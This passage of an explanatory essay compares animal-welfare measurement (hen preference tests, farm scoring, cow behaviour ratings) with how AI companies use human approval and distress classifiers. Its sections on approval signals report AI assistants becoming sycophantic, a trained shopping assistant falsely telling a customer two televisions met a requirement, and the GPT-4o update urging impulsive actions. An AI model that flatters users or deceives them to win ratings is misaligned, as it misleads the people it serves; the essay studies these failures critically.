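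All the hens first lived in moderately furnished pens. After 12 weeks, half of them moved to pens with features that most hens had liked in earlier research: deep shavings, a dust bath, high perches, a sheltered nest and treats such as sweetcorn, spaghetti and cheese. The others moved to wire-floored pens half the length, where they heard white noise for four hours a day and faced small frights, such as recorded alarm calls or a jet of water at their tail feathers.

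The researchers trained 24 of the hens to peck an orange circle of one intensity for a mealworm, and not to peck a circle of another intensity, which brought a puff of air. They then tested these hens with intermediate shades after about 6 and 24 weeks in the new pens. At the end, each hen chose seven times between a pen like her own and one like her first pen. About 73% of hens from the better pens and 25% of those from the worse ones preferred the pen like their own.

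| Measure | Pens most hens like, compared with pens most dislike | Hens that preferred their own pen, compared with hens that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism at 6 weeks | No clear difference | More optimistic |
| Optimism at 24 weeks | No clear difference overall | No clear difference |
| Scratching and pecking the ground | More at both times | More at 6 weeks only |
| Water in droppings, which rises with stress | Less at both times | No clear difference |
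| Blood glucose | No clear difference | Lower at 6 weeks only |
| Pulse when handled, at the end | 309 beats a minute, against 330 | 309 beats a minute, against 329 |
| Corticosterone | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Optimism was therefore associated with a hen's own preference, not with the housing that most hens prefer. Even this result is fragile. It comes from comparing nine hens with fifteen, was barely significant (P = 0.048), and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The hens also showed their preferences months after the first mood test, and may have had different preferences at the time of that test.

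Paul and colleagues suggest that the difference had faded by 24 weeks because the hens got used to their pens, as people often get used to a lottery win or a serious injury. That may be right, but there was still a slight trend in the same direction at 24 weeks, and there is no need to explain why the difference disappeared until we are sure it existed. One comparison at 24 weeks went the other way, with hens in the better pens pecking less at the shade closest to the punished one.

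Some of the agreement is also weaker than it looks. Hens can scratch in litter only where it is provided, so more scratching partly reflects which pens had litter. The study made 168 comparisons between preference and the other indicators, and about eight would come out significant by chance if none of the differences were real. The white blood cell ratio and grooming, which had tracked choice in 2009, did not clearly differ between pens this time. Paul and colleagues suggest that the worse pens were not bad enough to affect some of the measures, because even those pens had a low perch and a basic nest.

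### Poor measures or several things to measure

Paul and colleagues concluded that the methods did not converge on "a precise state of animal welfare", but also that preference and a small set of indicators define welfare well. The measures may have been poor, or welfare may have several parts that can rise and fall separately, and their conclusions leave room for both explanations.

Unreliable tests alone could explain the results for mood. Suppose two tests measure the same mood, but repeating either one on the same hens gives a correlation of only 0.4. The highest correlation we could expect between the tests is then √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.4. With 24 hens, a correlation has to be about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so an experiment of this size would miss the connection about half the time. The lack of a link between judgement bias and any other indicator in Paul and colleagues' experiment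 is therefore weak evidence that judgement bias measures something different.

Poor measurement is a less convincing explanation for comfort behaviour. The 2011 analysis had up to 360 observations of each indicator, enough to detect quite weak correlations. Comfort behaviour can't have been just noise, since grooming did track the hens' choices. It seems more likely that a hen can be comfortable in one way and stressed in another. The measures also change at different speeds, since a hen builds strong leg bones over months but her pulse can change in seconds.

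So both explanations are probably true, but of different measures. Researchers could tell them apart by testing each hen repeatedly and using many more hens. If noise is the problem, the measures should then agree better, but if welfare has separate parts, some should still disagree however precise they are.

A farmer could choose between these two kinds of pen without waiting for the answer, because most of the clear differences, including stronger leg bones and a slower pulse, favoured the pens that most hens like. Measures can disagree about how well a hen is doing and still support the same decision. The choice is hard when one kind of housing is better for health and another for behaviour, as with the caged and free-range hens.

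### How the weights decide which farm passes

Welfare Quality, a European scheme for assessing farms, groups its measures under four principles: good feeding, good housing, good health and appropriate behaviour. Its rules for combining them limit how far a good score on one principle can make up for a bad score on another. Under a simple average with a pass mark of 60 out of 100, a farm that scored 80 on feeding, housing and behaviour would pass even if it scored 0 on health.

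| Invented scores | Farm A | Farm B |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 90 | 70 |
| Housing | 80 | 60 |
| Health | 70 | 40 |
| Behaviour | 20 | 80 |
| **Average, all equal** | **65** | **62.5** |
| **Average, health counts double** | **66** | **58** |
| **Average, behaviour counts double** | **56** | **66** |

With equal weights, both farms pass. If health counts double, Farm A scores (90 + 80 + 2 × 70 + 20) / 5 = 66 and passes, while Farm B fails. If behaviour counts double, the results are reversed.

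A scheme can also set a minimum for every score, so that high scores can't make up for very low ones. A minimum is easier to defend than an average to anyone who thinks that plenty of food can't compensate an animal for a life of frustration. But somebody still has to choose the number. If it is 30, Farm A fails whatever the weights, because its animals can do so little of what they are motivated to do. If it is 50, both farms fail.

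Splitting one thing into two measures also gives it extra weight, as in Duncan and Pillay's index. In the 2011 hen data, body weight and body condition score had a correlation of 0.56, so a scheme that included both would partly count the same thing twice. Nicol and colleagues point out that measures would be easy to combine if each stood for a separate part of welfare, but that the parts affect one another, as when an injury stops an animal resting comfortably.

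Measurement errors matter most near the pass mark. Suppose each of Farm B's four scores is typically off by 10 points, and the errors are independent. The equally weighted average is then typically off by about 5 points, so a farm that deserves 62.5 would fail about 31% of the time. If the errors instead come from one inspector who marks everything too harshly or too generously, they don't cancel out. The average is then off by about 10 points, and the farm would fail about 40% of the time.

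*AI for One Welfare* (2025), a review of automated welfare assessment, reports broad agreement on which indicators a full assessment needs but no agreement on how to weigh them by severity and duration. Experiments can inform the weights but not settle them because, as Fraser and colleagues argued, the disagreement is partly about values. An inspector can at least publish the four scores next to the verdict, so that people with other values can reach their own verdicts.

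### Judging the whole animal

An experienced stockperson may look at a herd and say that the cows seem content, without adding up any scores. Qualitative behaviour assessment turns this kind of impression into numbers. The assessor watches what the animals do and how they do it, and rates them on words such as "relaxed", "bored" and "playful". Welfare Quality includes this method, and two British farm assurance bodies use it.

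Russell, Randall and colleagues (2023), in *Use of qualitative behavioural assessment to investigate affective states*, tried this method on two groups of 48 dairy cows that lived indoors. For two weeks at a time, the cows had either an outdoor concrete yard or an inflated sailing buoy hanging in their building, and later they had both for nine weeks. One trained assessor watched each group for 20 minutes, then scored it on 20 words by marking a 125-millimetre line for each, which ran from completely absent to dominant across the whole group.

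The researchers grouped the words whose ratings rose and fell together, which produced two scales. One ran from fearful and bored to content, relaxed and positively occupied, and the other from apathetic and bored to lively, inquisitive and playful. The cows scored higher on both when they had the yard, the buoy or both.

This is encouraging, but the assessor could presumably see the yard and the buoy, and may have expected cows with more to do to look happier. The ratings of ordinary housing also seem to have come from the first two weeks of a 19-week trial, so a gradual change in the cows or the assessor could have been mistaken for an effect of enrichment. When the buoy was their only enrichment, the cows touched it for an average of only 6 to 10 minutes a day, though a short period of play could still improve the rest of a dull day.

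Russell and colleagues report that such ratings agreed with measures of physical health in some earlier studies but not in others. Disagreement doesn't always mean the ratings are wrong, since a cow with a minor infection might be in a good mood. But without that agreement, the method depends on the person using it.

An observer may see what they expect to see. In Frank Tuyttens's 2014 experiment, students who were falsely told that the cattle were hot recorded more panting, even though panting is fairly concrete. A word such as "content" leaves more room for expectation, because the observer has to decide what contentment looks like in a cow as well as whether the cow shows it.

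Two assessors are better than one if their errors differ. If both believe cows are happier outdoors, they may agree closely and both be wrong. Rating videos that don't show which cows have a yard would help more, but an inspector in the barn rarely has that option.

### When the keeper wants a good result

Expectations can mislead even an assessor with nothing to gain, and keepers often have a stake in the verdict, like the farmers who told Brambell to judge hens' welfare by their egg production.

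Productivity has some bearing on welfare. Heavier hens in the 2011 analysis tended to have less glucose and corticosterone in their blood, and hens in the better pens in 2022 weighed more, though the cheese and spaghetti they were fed may have contributed to that. But in 2011, more breast feather damage also went with lower signs of stress, and nobody would make feather damage a goal. A correlation in one set of pens does not make weight a measure of welfare on farms that breed and feed birds to gain weight.

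A keeper can influence a verdict without lying. Russell and colleagues rated their cows between 12:30 and 13:30 to avoid feeding, cleaning and visits from the vet. That makes sense in an experiment that compares cows at the same hour each time, but a farmer who set the time of an inspection could also choose a quiet hour, and the inspector would see the cows at their calmest. A zoo can report only the indicator that improved, and an assurance scheme whose members pay to belong has a reason to prefer weights and pass marks that let most members pass.

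These choices are hard to challenge afterwards because each can be reasonable on its own. It is safer to make them before anyone knows the results, and to have someone who doesn't profit from the animals set the weights and choose when to visit. That person may have other biases. For example, a campaigner against cages might give natural behaviour more weight than a vet would. Having an outsider decide therefore works best when the reasons for the weights are also public.

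### What automated monitoring leaves out

Cameras, microphones and sensors can watch farm animals all day, and software can turn the recordings into scores or warnings. This avoids some problems of inspection, because nobody can choose a good hour. It can also hide the uncertainties in a judgement behind a precise-looking number. *AI for One Welfare* traces how they enter:

1. People define welfare, often in different ways.
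2. They choose indicators that may reflect it only partly, or only for some purposes. Welfare Quality's measures work for whole farms, for example, but may not work for individual cows.
3. Human observers label examples for the software to learn from or for developers to test it against. They often disagree about signs such as lameness or the position of an animal's ears.
4. Sensors pick up dirt, noise and changes in farm routine along with the animals.
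5. The software makes its own errors, and may do worse on farms unlike those in its training data.
6. Someone combines the results and decides what should trigger a warning.

Developers usually report how well the software matches the human labels, which doesn't show how often the labels are wrong. Suppose observers are right about whether a cow is lame 80% of the time, and the software agrees with them 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the software is right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, although the developer can truthfully report 90% agreement. Software can be more accurate than its labels if the observers' mistakes are random, because random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples. If the observers share a misconception, the software will probably learn it.

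The review includes a small test of GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model that OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers gave it Welfare Quality's instructions and asked it to sort pictures of cows' hind legs, hindquarters and udders into clean and dirty. Each body part had eight test pictures, half of them dirty according to two experts, and the model classified each picture ten times.

It did best when the researchers removed everything but the relevant body part. Even then, it was right about 71% of the time for hind legs, 62% for hindquarters and 52% for udders, which is barely better than guessing. It recognised every dirty hind leg, but the published figures imply that it also classified nearly 60% of clean ones as dirty. The researchers suspect that brown patches and overlapping tails caused errors.

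Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so these results are weak evidence of how well software could do the job now. A better model would predict more reliably which cows the experts would call dirty, but the farmer would still have to decide how much dirt matters to a cow and how to weigh cleanliness against fear. *AI for One Welfare* notes that AI models already differ in how they weigh animals' interests, so a farmer who asks one for an overall verdict may not know whose values it reflects.

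Who builds the system also affects what it measures. The review warns that purely commercial developers may spread unvalidated measures, concentrate on productivity, and keep their data from farmers and public authorities. It also warns that developers concerned only with protecting animals may spread new measures of mood before they have been validated, or build tools that don't suit working farms. It calls for animal welfare scientists to take part in development. Their involvement would help more with making the measures valid than with choosing which values to prioritize.

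Someone also has to decide how bad a reading must be before the system warns the farmer. If it warns too often, the farmer may stop paying attention, so a designer may raise the threshold until the farmer can handle the number of warnings. The threshold then depends partly on how much time the farmer has, and a day without warnings may mean only that no cow's reading was bad enough to cross it. A farmer who is reassured by such a day may spend less time in the barn and be less likely to notice what the system missed.

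## Human choices and approval as evidence for an AI system

Companies that run chatbots and social media sites record what hundreds of millions of people do there, and infer from it what users like. A rating, a click or a return visit becomes an approval signal when a system takes it to mean that the user is satisfied. Each kind of signal can also have other causes:

| Signal | What the company records | What else could explain it |
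|---|---|---|
| Rating | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The answer flattered the user |
| Comparison | Which of two answers the user picks | Both were poor, and one was worse |
| Return visit | Whether the user comes back | Habit, or the lack of an alternative |
| Time spent | How long the user stays | The first few answers didn't help |

A user may stay for an hour because the answers keep failing, just as the tamarins spent longer over breakfast because their puzzle boxes were hard to empty.

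Two signals from the same people can conflict. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that long waits for an answer made users less likely to ask another question but had no detectable effect on their votes. The votes depended more on presentation, with users judging an answer more harshly when it appeared all at once than when the same words appeared gradually. Similarly, the walls of a farrowing stall affected which width sows seemed to prefer.

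### How a signal becomes a target

When people choose between an AI system's answers, the company often uses their choices to change the system, whereas an experimenter who watches a hen choose a floor just records the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. Developers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text, then train it on examples of ideal answers. Next they have it answer many requests, score the answers with reward signals, and adjust the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. One common reward signal comes from a preference model, a second AI model trained to predict which answers people will prefer.

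Social media sites do something similar when they decide which posts to show. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or spend at least two minutes on it.

An answer can earn a high score because it helped the user or because it pleased them, and training on those scores strengthens both tendencies. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated shopping assistant. A language model played a customer who needed a product with a certain feature and had to rely on the assistant for the facts. The customer's true benefit was 0 for buying nothing and –1 for buying a product without the feature. For a product with the feature, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

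Researchers trained an AI assistant on ratings that customers gave right after talking to it. Customers' satisfaction rose steadily, but the true benefit to them fell until it was negative. In one conversation, the trained assistant told a customer that two televisions had the resolution they wanted, though neither did. The customer was satisfied because the television hadn't arrived yet and they couldn't see the mistake.

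### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable or flattering. According to OpenAI, the model's answers also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 80 points and a flattering one 60, while users' ratings give them 60 and 90. If ratings make up a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 76 to 66. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 75 to 70. The flattering answer wins whenever ratings count for more than 40% of the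 total.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no formal test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the evaluations and user trial were positive. Two days later it changed the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

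This is a company's early explanation of its own mistake. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. It is clearer that the trial with users failed, because the signals OpenAI collected from them were favourable to a version it soon judged unfit to keep.

### What people choose when a chatbot flatters them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

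In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who got endorsement rated themselves about a point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the quality of the answers about half a point higher and were more inclined to use the chatbot again.

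The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the other chatbot was instructed to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may just have disliked being scolded unfairly. No one knew who was really at fault in these conflicts, so greater confidence wasn't always a mistake. But the effect on confidence was larger in two other experiments, where people imagined being posters whom the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong.

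*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to an animal preference test. In it, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then chose which to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

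The choice did reveal something people valued. A company would be wrong only if it concluded that people chose because the advice was better, much as an experimenter might misread why a hen uses a perch. In a separate three-week trial by the same team, people assigned to the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those assigned to the neutral one.

The researchers also chose which chatbots people could pick from. They made the neutral chatbot by passing its answers through a second model that removed validating language, which may have made the answers sound stilted. People might have preferred a warm chatbot that disagreed when it had reason to over all three. The challenging chatbot could also have acted as a decoy, and an experiment offering only two chatbots at a time would help to check this. Since 45% of people didn't choose the most popular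 chatbot, a company that gave it to everyone would serve many of them badly.

### Harms that approval misses

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, looked for conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, that might weaken users' own judgement. Automated tools classified 1.5 million conversations by three risks: that a user might come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or let the chatbot make a decision or write a message that ought to express the user's own values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of false belief, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

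The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it can't be fully explained by people rating talk about relationships more generously than talk about code. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

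In the few conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave more approval than average, while those who had acted against their own values gave much less. Some of the latter had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it at once. The low ratings are partly circular, since the tools often used the user's regret to identify this kind of harm.

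The two groups still resemble two failures of animal choice tests. Someone who likes a draft, sends it and regrets it is like the hen that enters a trap-nest without foreseeing the hours inside. A rating taken before the message was sent would have missed the regret. Someone who is pleased with a false belief is more like a fish that doesn't avoid phenol, because approval can't reveal a harm that the person hasn't noticed. This second comparison is looser because a person, unlike a fish, can learn of the error from a friend.

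Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models gives higher scores to answers that weaken judgement. They wrote 360 requests designed to draw out such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones the model scored highest. Answers that weaken judgement were about as common among those selected as among the rest. The preference model therefore didn't have the bias towards them that users' raw ratings seem to have, but it didn't select against them either.

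### Whether people want ever more flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found reason to doubt that more flattery always brings more approval. If it did, a system trained on approval would keep getting more flattering. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions, such as how to invest or divide a sum of money. They said which way they were leaning and then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The share of arguments supporting the person's leaning was 62% for the ordinary chatbot and 77% for the more sycophantic one.

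People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. They found that all of them favoured the user's leaning, but that models had not become more sycophantic since 2024.

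The ordinary chatbot also seems to have helped. It narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth and improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. With the more sycophantic version, the gap stayed about as wide as when people decided alone.

These results are more compatible with the others than they first appear, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with a chatbot stripped of validation, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to an ordinary chatbot that already flattered. People may like flattery up to roughly the amount that companies now supply. They may also want more of it after a quarrel with a friend than when choosing an investment. If so, flattery is unlikely to increase without limit, but training on approval would still push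 a system towards the amount people like most, even if a different amount would be better for them.

### Time spent, effort and familiarity

Time seems a more serious measure than a thumbs-up, because people give up something to spend it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's engagement ranking gave users what they said they wanted. In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user whether they wanted to see more posts like each one.

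Users rated the posts picked by Twitter's ranking slightly higher overall than recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political posts. The ranking's political posts expressed much more anger, and its posts in general left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than without it.

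This only loosely resembles the rats' wanting without liking. Motivation tests make an animal push a heavier door, whereas a social media site makes scrolling as easy as possible, so a user who scrolls for another minute has shown very little about how much the posts matter to them. The waiting times in *Worth the Wait?* are closer to a motivation test, because a delay, like a heavier door, is an obstacle, and people asked for less as it grew. The 806 users also weren't reporting enjoyment. Someone may not want to see more angry posts but still think it important to know about what they describe.

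Familiarity is harder to assess. Most people's idea of a chatbot comes from models that flatter, so they may prefer what they know, as caged hens did at first. But in the three-week trial, even after twelve conversations with a neutral or challenging chatbot, people found it less helpful than others found the flattering one. Participants did not then choose among the three, which would have been a better test.

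### When the system changes what it measures

Experience in a preference test can change an animal's choices, as the outdoor run did for the caged hens. But the test doesn't normally train the experimenter to change the animal's tastes. The experimenter has no reason to care whether hens come to like wire floors, and the apparatus stays the same whatever they choose. An AI system trained on human approval, by contrast, can raise its score by serving people better or by making them easier to please, and the score doesn't show which it has done.

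Suppose 60% of users approve of a chatbot's answers in January and 70% in June. The answers may have improved. Or they may be the same, and users may have come to expect agreement and stopped wanting anything else. Or the dissatisfied users may have left.

There is some evidence that the second kind of change can happen. After three weeks, people who used the flattering chatbot had become nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap stayed wider among people who used the neutral one. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that a ranking has shown them. Over time, the ranking therefore also shapes the list of recent posts that the researchers used as a baseline, so comparing the two would understate the ranking's influence.

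None of this shows that any current system has learned through training to change people's tastes so that they are easier to please, and the shifts may be small or temporary. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility to political opponents, even after three months in some cases.

A change in taste can be good, as when a good music teacher changes what a pupil enjoys. Sharma and colleagues suggest asking whether a person's beliefs are still accurate, and whether their judgements and actions still reflect their own deeper values. This standard is sensible but hard to apply from a transcript. They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, but warn that their method would miss any distortion the person didn't notice or mention.

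### The case for relying on choice

Despite these faults, there are good reasons to give people's choices a lot of weight. Adults are entitled to decide what they read and whom they ask for advice, even when they choose badly. A system that overrides their choices for their own good treats them as less than competent.

Choices can also reveal what people get wrong about themselves. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that the reasons people gave for wanting help with emails didn't predict which emails they preferred help with. They tended to mention urgency, perhaps because urgent emails are easier to remember and because it sounds better than wanting to avoid effort. People can easily give a respectable answer in a survey, but it is harder to keep up a pretence by paying for something every month. This argument supports using subscriptions and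 other choices that require people to give something up as evidence, but gives much less support to using a thumbs-up, which requires no sacrifice.

The strongest reason to count people's approval as evidence is that setting it aside gives more power to the assessor. Someone at the company then has to decide which answers are good for people, and that person may be wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect of their ordinary, sycophantic chatbot. About 82% expected it to push people with opposite leanings further apart, but it brought them closer together. An assessor who had banned the chatbot because of that prediction would have taken away something that helped. The Brambell committee made a similar mistake when it reasoned that hens' feet were unsuited to chicken wire.

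This is a good argument against ignoring what people choose, but a weaker defence of training on approval, because the company that counts the approval also chose the options, the signals and the weight given to each signal.

### Asking later and asking for second thoughts

Many proposed fixes keep people's judgements as the standard but collect them differently. The simplest is to ask people what they want instead of watching what they do. Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly twenty posts for each user, based on whether the user had said they wanted more like them. The new top ten posts were less angry and less partisan. They were also less hostile, but mainly because attacks on the user's own side had gone, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This suggests that considered preferences can be partisan too, though the result may not hold for a whole site because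 there were so few posts to choose from.

Another remedy is to ask people for their ratings later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that people who judge an answer at once rely on cues such as how fluent it sounds, but can later consider what happened when they used it. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm just to collect their opinions, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcome. After each conversation with the shopping assistant, another model worked out what the customer would buy and whether it met the requirement, and the customer gave a rating only after that. Training on these ratings raised both satisfaction and true benefit.

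The method works because the model that predicts the outcome doesn't see the assistant's sales talk, so the assistant can't influence the prediction and no longer gains by making a customer too hopeful. The researchers report that it also helped in a study with real people. But whether a television has the right resolution is a simple fact, and nobody can simulate with the same confidence whether someone will be glad in five years that they left their husband.

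Raters can also try to predict long-term effects themselves. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six pieces of advice twice, first by what the person asking would most want at that moment and then by what would help most in the longer run. Asking the two questions separately takes little extra effort and shows where the answers conflict. The second ranking is still a forecast, as the paper acknowledges, and the rater making it won't be affected by the outcome.

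*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a more ambitious standard, reflective endorsement, which judges a whole course of events by whether the person supports it given the preferences they end up with. This would catch the regretted message. But the person's answer depends on when they are asked, since they may resent a piece of advice after a week, be grateful for it after a year and resent it again after ten. The standard is weakest where a system has changed what the person values or believes, because someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may sincerely endorse the conversations that led them to it.

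Offering people a choice of chatbot styles doesn't solve the problem either, because most people in the three-way test picked the flattering one. OpenAI has promised that expert testers' doubts can block a release even when users rate it well. That might have stopped the April update, but it brings back the risk that a few people will decide for everyone based on their own tastes.

Asking later seems the most useful of these repairs for advice whose results soon become clear, such as what to buy or how to fix a boiler. For advice about relationships or beliefs, a company could randomly assign consenting users to different versions of a chatbot and ask all of them months later, including those who had stopped using it, how things had turned out. Comparing the groups could reveal whether one version had changed what its users wanted, but not whether the change was for the better. The company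 would also have to keep the answers out of training, because once the system learns to elicit favorable answers, they become another approval signal.

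## Detecting distress in people and measuring what AI use does to them

People in crisis may never click a thumbs-up or answer a survey, so companies that run chatbots also look for signs of distress in what users write.

The usual tool is a classifier, a small AI model that reads a conversation and sorts it into categories. Anthropic runs one on conversations with Claude to look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it finds them, the site displays a banner with helplines. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide. These false alarms do little harm because a novelist can ignore the banner, but they mean that a count of flagged users would overestimate how many were at risk.

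OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's first estimates of how often such signs appear:

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possibly heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

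Some users appear in more than one row. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week by February 2026. If the shares had not changed, 0.15% of users would be about 1.35 million people. The update gave no new estimates, and OpenAI had warned that the first ones might change a good deal as its methods improved.

### Why most alarms can be false

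Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 1,500 of them (0.15%) are at serious risk of suicide. A classifier catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| Invented numbers | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is correct for 99% of users, but only 12% of the people it flags are at risk. So many users aren't at risk that even a small error rate among them produces thousands of false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the users who aren't at risk, about 57% of the people it flagged would be at risk. But companies usually reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging someone, which makes the classifier miss more people who are at risk. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and says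 it has to tolerate some false alarms.

False alarms also make it hard to estimate how common a rare condition is. In the example, the classifier flags 1.13% of users, over seven times the true share. A researcher who knew both error rates could calculate the true share, 0.15%. But if she believed that the classifier wrongly flagged 1.1% of people without the condition instead of 1%, she would get 0.04%. OpenAI did not publish error rates with its estimates, so outsiders can't tell how far off they might be.

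A second check can remove many false alarms. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative for the company to notify if the user seems to be in danger. When software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case before anyone sends a notice, which contains no details of the conversation. If reviewers in the example dismissed 95% of the false alarms and upheld 90% of the correct ones, about 71% of the notices would concern someone at risk. But the number of at-risk people missed would rise from 150 to 285 out of 1,500.

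How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. An unnecessary banner is a minor nuisance, but an unnecessary message to someone's mother may frighten her and make the user less willing to confide in anyone. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a pilot study in which 8% of participants set off a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none met the criteria for contacting the person. Some of these participants may still have been distressed without needing an urgent call.

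### People who show nothing

A classifier can detect distress only from what people write. Someone who is severely depressed may ask for a pasta recipe or stop writing altogether. Counting the classifier's alerts would make this person look well, just as counting bouts of pacing makes an inactive animal look well.

OpenAI's categories make this kind of error more likely. The company began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It has no separate category for depression and relies on its work on suicide to catch the most acute cases. Its estimates therefore leave out people who are depressed but don't mention suicide or show one of the other signs.

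Unlike a keeper worried about a quiet pig, an AI company can't go and look at a user who has stopped writing. The user may be depressed, busy, happier than before or using another chatbot. To estimate how many distressed people its classifier misses, the company could invite a random sample of users, including inactive ones, to complete a clinical questionnaire. The most withdrawn people might not reply, so the estimate would probably still be too low.

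Software can also misjudge what people do write. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI says it sometimes didn't block content it should have, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

Anthropic has also used software to judge whether conversations make people feel better. The data came from about 4.5 million conversations in April 2025, and Anthropic refined its categories until people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of labels in a test set. It found that people who came to Claude for advice, coaching or company typically wrote more positively as the conversation went on. Anthropic took this to suggest that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. But people often end a conversation by saying thank you, however they feel, and even a real improvement might not outlast the conversation.

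In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a court had combined a number of cases about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. The company asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerged in court. In June, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI and had asked for information on a wide range of topics. The company said it was cooperating.

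### Finding a fair comparison

Even a perfect detector of distress wouldn't show whether a chatbot had caused it, because people may turn to chatbots when they already feel bad. Finding the cause requires trials, which have many of the same problems as trials of enrichment.

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. By the end, people were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues point out.

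Comparisons between the versions are more informative. Among people who spent the same time talking, those with either voice were a little less lonely than those with text. The coefficients were 0.03 and 0.04, which is tiny whether the units are points on the four-point loneliness scale or standard deviations. The comparison also adjusts for time, and people talked for longer when the chatbot had a voice. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can distort the result.

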